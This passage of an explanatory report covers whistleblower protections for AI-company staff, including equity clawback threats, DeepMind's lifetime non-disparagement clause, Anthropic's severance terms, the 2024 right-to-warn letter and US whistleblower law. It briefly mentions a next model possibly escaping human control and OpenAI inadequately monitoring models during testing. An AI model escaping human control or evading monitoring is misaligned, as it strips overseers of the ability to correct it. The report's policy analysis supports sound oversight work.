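Most people would give up more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of losing nearly everything they own. Suppose the units make up 85 percent of her family's wealth, as Kokotajlo estimated his did, so the family has about $2.35 million in total. Economists often model caution about risk with logarithmic utility, which assumes that halving a person's wealth hurts equally whether they are rich or poor. A probability *p* of losing the units for good is then as bad as a certain loss of $2.35 million × (1 − 0.15ᵖ), or about $407,000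 for a 10 percent chance.

| Chance of exclusion | Expected cost, five-year delay | Expected cost, units never sold | Equivalent certain loss, units never sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $8,000 | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| 5% | $38,000 | $100,000 | $213,000 |
| 10% | $76,000 | $200,000 | $407,000 |

Even in the top row, she might reasonably decide that publishing an article is not worth $44,000 to her, since most of the benefit goes to other people. She also has to guess the probability, and it is hard to rule out 1 percent, or even 5, when a condition is as vague as compliance with company policies. She could avoid most of the cost by selling her shares before she speaks. But if she owns more shares than she can sell in one tender, she would have to wait for later ones, and a warning about a model may be useless if it comes a year late.

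The weakest part of the example is its assumption of a constant price. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold in the two years to August 2026. Even after dilution from new shares, someone shut out in 2024 and readmitted in 2026 would probably have ended up richer, though nobody could have counted on that in 2024.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Two of the three companies have now listed. SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) reported that shortly before listing, the company moved a vesting date for employee shares from May to April, which it expected to ease staff worries about how much they could sell. Now that SpaceX shares trade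 publicly, a ban from its tenders no longer prevents people from selling their shares. But a listing does not by itself cancel a repurchase right, so former employees would still have to check the terms of their awards.

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares that day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). The rest were under a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a period after a listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the timetable. Current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could immediately sell up to 315 million shares. More locked-up shares become saleable on December 15 and on three dates in January and February, and the remainder after earnings reports over the following year.

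In early December, Anthropic's staff still could not sell most of their shares. But a lock-up that ends on fixed dates gives the company much less leverage than a tender offer it can run as it likes, and the first release of shares included both current and former staff. Anthropic still controls equity that has not yet vested. A listing also makes the financial cost of a warning more visible, because colleagues can watch the share price fall on the day the warning appears, and it subjects the company to further duties under securities law.

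OpenAI has kept the older arrangement for longer. 李 reported in *IPO前再套现* that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had set no date by August. Сарычева reported in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* that the listing might slip to 2027. Until OpenAI lists, its employees depend mainly on tender offers and on the promises it made in June 2024.

### Can equity make it easier to speak?

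Once employees sell their shares, the money can make them harder to intimidate. About 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's $6.6 billion tender of October 2025, for an average of $11 million each, and about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Someone with $11 million can afford to lose a job, hire a lawyer and take years to find other work. Several sellers also moved remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity, and so gave up their personal stake in those shares.

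The sums at Anthropic are even larger. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each. Early employees hold far more than recent recruits, who may have little vested equity and a strong reason to keep quiet until they have more. Employees also don't always sell when they can. 金融界 cites a report that Anthropic staff sold less in a tender earlier in 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion investors had wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the listing. Coxon resigned publicly about ten weeks before that listing, so the prospect of a sale does not keep everyone from leaving.

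Equity might also give employees a reason to care about safety. If a catastrophe would destroy the company, employees whose wealth depends on its value in ten years should want to hear about the danger early. That is a decent reason to report a problem to a manager or the board, but a poor one to tell the public, since disclosure may lower the share price at once. The incentive also weakens if staff can sell their shares within months. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit.

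Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, which has no economic value but carries a vote on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees generally choose a majority of the board. Employees could use their vote to insist on caution, but they could also use it against trustees who wanted to slow the company down, and most of them would be voting with their own shares in mind.

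## What do other AI developers' contracts and policies say?

OpenAI threatened departing employees' equity to get a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Google DeepMind got a similar promise from many of its London staff when it hired them, through a clause in their employment contracts. The clause became public in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had just resigned, told the BBC that she was defying it. The Washington Post, which had read one contract and interviewed two current employees, reported on November 3 that DeepMind staff were protesting against the clause. Both employees asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

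### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The contract forbids the employee to criticise Google publicly, during and after employment. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), Spider's Web's Polish account of the Post's reporting, notes that the ban has no end date. Google has not disclosed how many people signed the contract, according to Radar Digital.

One legal objection to OpenAI's clause is that the company arguably gave employees nothing in return for their silence. That objection does not work against Google's clause, because Google gave employees a job in return. Applicants could also read the clause and turn the job down, though few can have known what they might later want to criticise. However, nothing in the reporting suggests that Google tied the clause to vested equity, so Google would probably have to go to court to punish a critic.

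Liguori joined DeepMind as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to manage electricity flow through the grid. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she came to object to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. Google has said this work is not directed at sensitive military tasks. In April 2026 the company also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori and more than 600 colleagues had petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal. She resigned on October 20 and began giving interviews.

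Liguori's complaint was about military contracts Google already had. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts it with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. The press had already reported much of what she criticised, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have done little to stop her, but the non-disparagement clause still covered her criticism. She told Breese that she had always been prepared to be fired for her activism but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She spoke out anyway, and in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) she urged others to do the same, arguing that employees imagine tighter limits than they really face.

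A second DeepMind researcher resigned in October over the company's military work. The two departures led UK colleagues to check their own contracts, where they found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees then discussed the clause on an internal platform, where some criticised it openly and others posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that researchers also petitioned their bosses to remove the clause. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (also quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

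A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from new hires' contracts. The spokesperson added that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and had internal channels for concerns.

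Even after these concessions, new hires apparently still may not criticise Google while they work there. Employees hired on the older terms still have the whole clause in their contracts, and Google's assurance helps them only after they leave. A current employee who thinks a published safety report is misleading is no freer to say so publicly than before.

Former employees also have to trust that Google will not change its mind. An English court might be reluctant to let the company sue someone who had relied on its assurance, and UK law also limits such clauses. But a worried former employee would have to pay a lawyer to find that out. I think the employees' best argument is that Google would lose little by deleting the clause if it doesn't intend to use it.

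Google may be moving toward this view. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reported on December 1 that the company was looking to amend the existing contracts retroactively. She quotes no one from Google's management about this, so her report is best treated as unconfirmed.

During this dispute, DeepMind's London staff are due to vote on a union that would negotiate for about 1,200 employees. Its organisers want a right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. Employees told Steinhorn that management's position is that a union may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts people work on. If management is right, a union might also be unable to insist on bargaining over the non-disparagement clause. Employees have other leverage, though, because they are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them.

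Spider's Web fairly points out, in Google's favour, that criticising an employer does not make an employee an impartial judge. Critics can misjudge a risk or lack the full context. That is a reason for Google to answer them, and perhaps for the public to be sceptical of them, but it hardly justifies a lifelong ban.

Liguori told Steinhorn that, based on her research, no other frontier developer has a clause this restrictive. She may be right about current contracts, but most of those are not public, and OpenAI's abandoned clause lasted just as long.

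### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's use of similar terms became public in mid-2024, soon after the revelations about OpenAI. A LessWrong user, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. The user knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

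Several current and former employees replied that they had signed no such agreement. One had just reread their employment contract and found no such term. This was limited evidence, because OpenAI's staff would not have found the ban on criticism in their employment contracts either and saw it only when they left.

An Anthropic co-founder then conceded most of the allegation. The company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, which pay departing employees in exchange for promises, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The co-founder denied that Anthropic had ever tied the terms to vested equity but acknowledged that using them routinely "conflicts with our mission". Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 1, about two weeks after Piper's first story on OpenAI.

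The co-founder also said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it, and expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. The original critic objected that "unclear" seemed to imply that no agreement had plainly required secrecy, and asked Anthropic to confirm on the record that some had. Anthropic said it would continue to honour its existing obligations, including those in mutual agreements. OpenAI had also kept its mutual agreements in force.

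Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's because employees who refused to sign lost only their severance pay and kept everything they had already earned. A court would probably also have been more willing to enforce the promise not to criticise the company, because employees received new money for making it. The effect on the public was much the same, since people who had worked on the company's models could not criticise it and might not be able to explain why.

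A company can have a decent reason to offer such a deal. If it dismisses someone for good cause, it may want to pay them not to complain publicly that the dismissal was unfair. But it could achieve this with a much narrower clause that covers only the dismissal, lets the person say they signed it, and leaves them free to criticise the company's later conduct.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. In the October 2024 version, the company committed not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it did use would let people raise those concerns and disclose that the clause existed.

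Anthropic's policy is better than Google's assurance because it is in writing and also covers current employees. But Anthropic can revise it, and an objection to a lawful military contract, like Liguori's, might not count as a safety concern.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Of these three companies, Meta has the clearest record of enforcing a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a critical memoir, had signed one as part of her severance agreement. In March 2025, at Meta's request, an arbitrator issued an emergency ruling ordering her to stop promoting the book. She had worked on public policy rather than AI, and it is not publicly known whether Meta's AI researchers sign the same terms, but they would have reason to take any such clause seriously.

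Microsoft announced in 2022 that its settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop US workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or a breach of wage law. This helps people who have been mistreated at work, but does little for an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, since releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

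Least is known about xAI. The risk management framework it published in August 2025 says that employees who report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies have whistleblower protections, but it doesn't explain how those protections work. I know of no published xAI employment contract or exit agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff may criticise the company.

### Policies for raising concerns

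A contract determines what employees may not say. Companies also have policies, often called speak-up or whistleblowing policies, on how staff should report a problem. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to give some of their staff an internal reporting channel, but companies had begun to describe such channels before the law took effect.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after the row over its exit agreements. Employees can raise a concern with a manager, with the human resources, legal or compliance teams, or through a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith and recognises their right to go to government agencies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers how the company tests for and handles dangerous capabilities, directs employees to the same policy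 if they think the company is breaking the framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 described a more specialised process, in which staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to one or more board members. Anthropic also promised to protect people who made reports from retaliation.

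The two processes have different weaknesses. OpenAI's covers a wide range of complaints, but many of them go to lawyers and managers who work for the people being complained about. Anthropic's can bypass the executive most likely to have a conflict of interest, but it was designed for breaches of one policy, so an employee who thought the policy itself was too weak could not have used it to report that.

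Google, Meta and Microsoft rely more on general codes of conduct, which cover subjects such as bribery and harassment. All three prohibit retaliation. Google's code has long ended with the words "if you see something that you think isn't right – speak up!" Staff are familiar with general codes, but someone who handles complaints about expenses may not know what to do with a worrying test result from a new model.

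None of these policies encourages employees to take concerns to the press. The rules on talking to outside evaluators are less clear, because a company may ask an evaluator to investigate an incident without telling staff how much they may share. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it fired in October 2026 was partly about this.

### Grading the policies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade developers from A to F. The experts consider more than thirty indicators in six areas. Whistleblowing falls under governance and accountability, where they look at whether a company has published its policy, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns.

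In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Most of the indicators concern matters other than whistleblowing, such as risk assessment and safety research, so a company could considerably improve its treatment of whistleblowers without changing its overall grade. The grades predate the protest at DeepMind.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has focused on getting AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 it launched a campaign for this, supported by more than thirty organisations and academics. OpenAI was then the only leading developer to have published its policy in full. When a policy is public, employees can get independent advice on it before they use it, and applicants can compare employers before they sign anything. Publishing a policy also takes little effort, so a company that refuses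 invites suspicion.

Still, a company can have a good policy and be a bad place to raise concerns. Google had a code of conduct and internal channels when Liguori returned from maternity leave in August 2025. She told Breese that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. She then posted links to news articles about it in internal channels, and those containing the word "genocide" were deleted under a rule against "aggressive language". Google might reasonably want to moderate a workplace forum, but its code of conduct is unlikely to reassure an employee who has had this experience.

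The Initiative therefore also asks companies for evidence that their systems work, such as how many reports they receive and how many people complain of retaliation afterwards. But if a company received no reports in a year, its staff might have had nothing to report or might not have trusted the hotline. An anonymous employee survey, run by someone outside the company, would help show which was true.

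## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter ask for?

On June 4, 2024, eighteen days after Piper's first story about OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former AI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked every leading AI developer to give up such agreements and to make further commitments. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the letter's organisers were Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, and Daniel Ziegler, who had left the company in 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group for free.

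Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Kokotajlo, Ziegler, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at DeepMind. The six anonymous signers were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. Of the five signers who were current employees, only Nanda gave his name. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and wanted to make clear that the letter was not just about OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

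Kokotajlo said that the current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. But thirteen people are a tiny fraction of the two companies' staff, so the letter is poor evidence of what most employees thought.

### The argument

The signers' case went roughly as follows:

1. AI companies know things about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that nobody outside knows.
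2. They have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so nobody can count on them all to share it voluntarily.
3. Without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.
4. Confidentiality agreements stop those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be the one failing to act.
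5. Whistleblower law doesn't fill the gap, because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct and no law yet regulates many of the risks.

Hilton gave a more concrete version of the argument, which Zvi reproduces. OpenAI had publicly committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities. If it gave testers too little time, the testers could complain only to the company, and outsiders would never learn that it had broken its promise. This version is more persuasive because it works even for someone who thinks the risk of human extinction is negligible.

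Although the letter said that companies could not be relied on, it asked them to promise to follow a set of principles. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, explains that he and his colleagues meant the principles to guide future laws as well as company policies. In the meantime, employees and the public could use them to judge whether a company was behaving properly.

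### Criticism, anonymous reports and open debate

The letter first asked companies not to make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. To comply, a company would have to delete its non-disparagement clauses, or at least add an exception for risk, and let critics take part in share sales. Saunders says this principle covers only public information and personal opinions. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. That would include concerns about bias as well as extinction, but not a grievance about a manager.

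The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees could share confidential information through it. Saunders's example of what to avoid is a hotline to a single director, who can identify the caller and bury the complaint. In his preferred design, a report goes simultaneously to every director, an official at a regulator and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. The independent organisation would keep the details secret, but could announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

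Third, companies would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected. Saunders imagines a company that encourages employees to post every month about how their safety work is going. The company would break the principle if managers quietly reprimanded employees for negative posts.

Zvi thought these three requests "should be entirely uncontroversial", though he wished the signers luck with the third. But most employers would find Saunders's interpretation of open criticism controversial, because it includes the right to publish confidential information that is not intellectual property, such as internal discussions in which a company admits it doesn't care whether its systems make fair decisions.

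### Going public as a last resort

The most contested request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". The signers said employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, the signers wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

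Under that last condition, OpenAI's staff could have gone public immediately in June 2024. OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline two months earlier, but it did not also reach regulators and independent experts, as the signers required. The signers wanted to give companies a reason to build a proper process, which they might otherwise never do.

Saunders gives an example of how the principle would work afterwards. An employee called Eve reports a concern anonymously. When she gets no reply within the 30 days company policy allows, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. If she instead ignored the process and posted a rant containing intellectual property, the principle would not protect her.

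This principle has no exception for trade secrets, and Saunders takes it to cover all confidential information related to a concern. Eve could presumably reveal part of a training method if nobody could understand the danger without it, but the limit on unnecessary disclosure would rule out most such details.

A case in which the company replies but disagrees is harder to judge than Eve's, in which the company never replies. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time, according to a letter from House Democrats described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The employees had received an answer, though a bad one in hindsight, and the right-to-warn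 letter included no test for deciding whether the process had failed at that point.

### Replies and objections

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and already had an anonymous hotline. A Google spokesman declined to comment. Neither company said whether it accepted the principles. Ziegler told CNN in response to OpenAI's statement that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

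Joshua Achiam of OpenAI responded more bluntly than his employer. In posts that Zvi quotes, he accepted that some form of whistleblower protection had to exist, but thought the letter's version would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit. He wrote that leaks from frontier developers could be "outright dangerous", and that it would have been enough to ask for a right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. That description leaves out the limits the signers set on disclosure when it calls their proposal "carte blanche". But Achiam had a point about security, because once an employee publishes a weakness in a model's safeguards, nobody can take it back, even if the employee misjudged the risk.

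Achiam also feared that a right to warn would damage trust inside the companies. He argued that their leaders had long let staff voice fears of catastrophe on the understanding that nobody would share confidential information. In his view, product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to talk about a launch afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This only partly answers him, since an objection in a meeting is much less threatening than a call to a reporter. Still, asking for the right to warn did not prevent Saunders and Ziegler from later finding jobs at Anthropic.

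Employees may also be mistaken. When the letter came out, Kokotajlo told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it ran with OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff believed that this version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Microsoft denied at the time that the tests had used any OpenAI model. The NZ Herald republished the report with both accounts, and readers had no way to tell which was right. Under the signers' proposal, experts at the independent organisation could examine such a claim before the public heard it, which is a good solution as long as both employees and companies use the process.

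The hardest objection to meet seems to be that no neutral party decides when the process has failed. The employee will tend to think it has, while the company, which can punish the employee, will tend to think it hasn't. Zvi concluded that the principle as written would do more harm than good, partly because he doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible. He preferred to keep the rules and expect people to break them when the danger was grave enough, and to accept the consequences. But he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who did so.

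Zvi's approach would discourage frivolous leaks, but it would also discourage anyone who couldn't afford to lose their job, however good their evidence. It might be better to let the independent organisation decide. If its experts agreed that the company had not dealt with a serious concern, the employee could go public without risking dismissal. Saunders's proposal is similar, but it doesn't give the organisation this power.

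Other critics complained that the signers had revealed too little. The journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, found few specific allegations and suggested confidentiality agreements might be the reason. He also thought such letters included surprisingly little about what safe development would look like. CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, similarly regretted in *The Open Letter* that the signers had focused on legal agreements instead of the dangers of AI. Confidentiality can excuse the signers for leaving out facts, but hardly for leaving out their opinions on these subjects. But people who disagree about which dangers matter most can still agree on how to report them.

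### The Senate hearing

Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that penalised employees for raising concerns. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked him how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to Altman, saying that the open letter's signers had announced they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That quotation comes from Kokotajlo's resignation email, not the open letter.

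Saunders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 17, 2024, along with three other former insiders. They were Helen Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board until November 2023; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) includes the open letter as an appendix and supplies some of the detail that Newton had found missing. Saunders testified that, for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4, and that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. His account bears on Achiam's worry about dangerous leaks because he told the senators how serious the weaknesses had been without explaining how to exploit them, though this is easier to do with a past problem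 than with one the company denies.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She asked for legal channels for reporting safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) covers the discussion that followed. Toner pointed out that insiders had to guess whether a concern about AI was enough of a financial matter for the SEC. Mitchell said she had to teach herself the difference between blowing the whistle and breaking an NDA, and she wanted an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions. Saunders asked Congress to protect reports of risks to society as well as suspected crimes. The letter had asked companies for promises, but the witnesses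 wanted legislation, and states have since passed some of it.

### What companies had adopted by late 2026

The public evidence supports roughly these ratings, though it is thin for Meta and thinner for xAI:

| Developer | Freedom to criticise | Anonymous route to board, regulators and independent experts | Culture of open criticism | Protection for going public as a last resort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
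| Anthropic | Mostly | Partly | Partly | None promised |
| OpenAI | Mostly | Partly | Disputed | None promised |
| Google DeepMind | Partly | Little | Little | None promised |
| Meta | No | Little | Little | None promised |
| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None promised |

Companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement. AIWI reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had scored 10 out of 10 in the AI Safety Index for stating that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. Google's score now looks too high, since DeepMind's lifetime clause became public only later in the year. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable in quality but that the company undermines it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

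No developer is known to offer an anonymous process that reaches all three kinds of recipient. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, has a separate category for AI safety concerns, but AIWI objected in a preliminary review that the policy's protections against retaliation might not be legally binding. AIWI separately found that four of six major AI companies did not publish their whistleblowing policies, which prevents outsiders from reviewing them. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to AIWI's 2025 campaign to get these policies published.

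OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 makes its culture hard to rate. Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. If that is true, OpenAI punished the kind of conversation the letter's signers wanted to protect. OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns.

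No frontier developer has publicly promised to tolerate the release of confidential information as a last resort. On October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer their questions. As Constantin reports it, their request is broader than the letter's because it does not require employees to try an internal process first.

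## What do general US laws protect?

The signers of the 2024 letter asked companies for promises partly because they thought whistleblower law mostly covered illegal conduct, and they were broadly right. The United States has no general law that protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing or danger. Congress has instead passed separate laws for separate industries, often after a disaster or scandal, and the Department of Labor enforces more than twenty of them. There are such laws for airline mechanics, nuclear plant operators and truck drivers, but not for AI researchers.

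Federal civil servants are better off. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets them report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken the law. A government scientist who tested a dangerous model could rely on that right, while the engineers who built the model would have to fit their concern into a law written for some other purpose. These are the main candidates:

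| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of companies with registered securities, their consolidated subsidiaries and some contractors | Suspected shareholder, mail, wire or bank fraud, or breaches of SEC rules | A supervisor or internal investigator, a federal agency, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |
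| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of any company who have reported to the SEC in writing | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees, but not contractors | Suspected breaches of any federal, state or local law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague able to investigate or fix the problem | Damages, court orders, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
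| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Suspected breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| Federal contractor law, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Employees of most federal contractors and subcontractors | Misconduct or lawbreaking on federal contracts, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, responsible managers | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
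| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Employees, contractors and consultants | Suspected breaches of law | A government official or lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims |
| National Labor Relations Act | Employees other than supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, the labour board, sometimes the public | Reinstatement, back pay |

Only the labour law gives much protection to someone who talks to the press, and it is mainly about working conditions.

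### Reporting fraud

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The law protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is fraudulent, even if they are mistaken. The Supreme Court made retaliation cases under the law easier to win in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) by holding that employees need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. They must show that the report contributed to their dismissal, and the employer can then defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employers also cannot force Sarbanes-Oxley claims into private arbitration, even when the employee's contract has an arbitration clause.

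Employees must first complain to the Department of Labor, and have only 180 days to do so. They can go to federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint.

Dodd-Frank, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, is more generous. It doubles back pay, usually allows six years to sue, and covers employers whether or not they are listed. But it does not protect employees who report only internally. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty, a data-centre owner, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed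 its 180-day deadline.

Employees of an unlisted developer such as OpenAI have less protection than those of a listed company, because Sarbanes-Oxley does not generally cover them. If they suspect that the company is deceiving investors and tell a manager, as the company encourages in its own policy, Dodd-Frank does not protect them either. To be protected, they would have to report to the SEC in writing before any retaliation begins. Federal appeals courts have also allowed employers to send Dodd-Frank claims to arbitration.

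### California and New York

California's whistleblower law matters most to AI employees because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. It covers internal complaints and applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for a safety tester. In 2023 the state's supreme court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* that a report is protected even if the person who receives it already knows about the violation.

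The burden of proof also favours the employee. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had sufficient other reasons for the dismissal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the $10,000 penalty meagre for companies with revenue above $500 million, but notes that an employee's own lawsuit could be a better deterrent. That seems right, since a year's lost pay and equity at a frontier developer can be many times the fine.

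The law has two serious gaps for AI. First, it excludes contractors, whom frontier developers often use for safety evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), according to LawAI. Second, it requires a suspected violation of law. If a company released a model able to plan crippling cyberattacks, as in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, an engineer in San Francisco would have to say which law the release broke. Since January 2026, the engineer may be able to cite SB 53, which forbids large developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the danger alone is not enough under the general law.

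New York's law requires less, because an engineer who reasonably believed that the release posed a substantial and specific danger to public safety could report it without naming a broken law. Before going to a public body, the engineer would generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, except in cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. The danger must still be specific, so a court might accept a demonstrated ability to attack hospitals' computers but reject a researcher's estimate that the next model has a 2 percent chance of escaping human control.

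### Federal contracts, trade secrets and labour law

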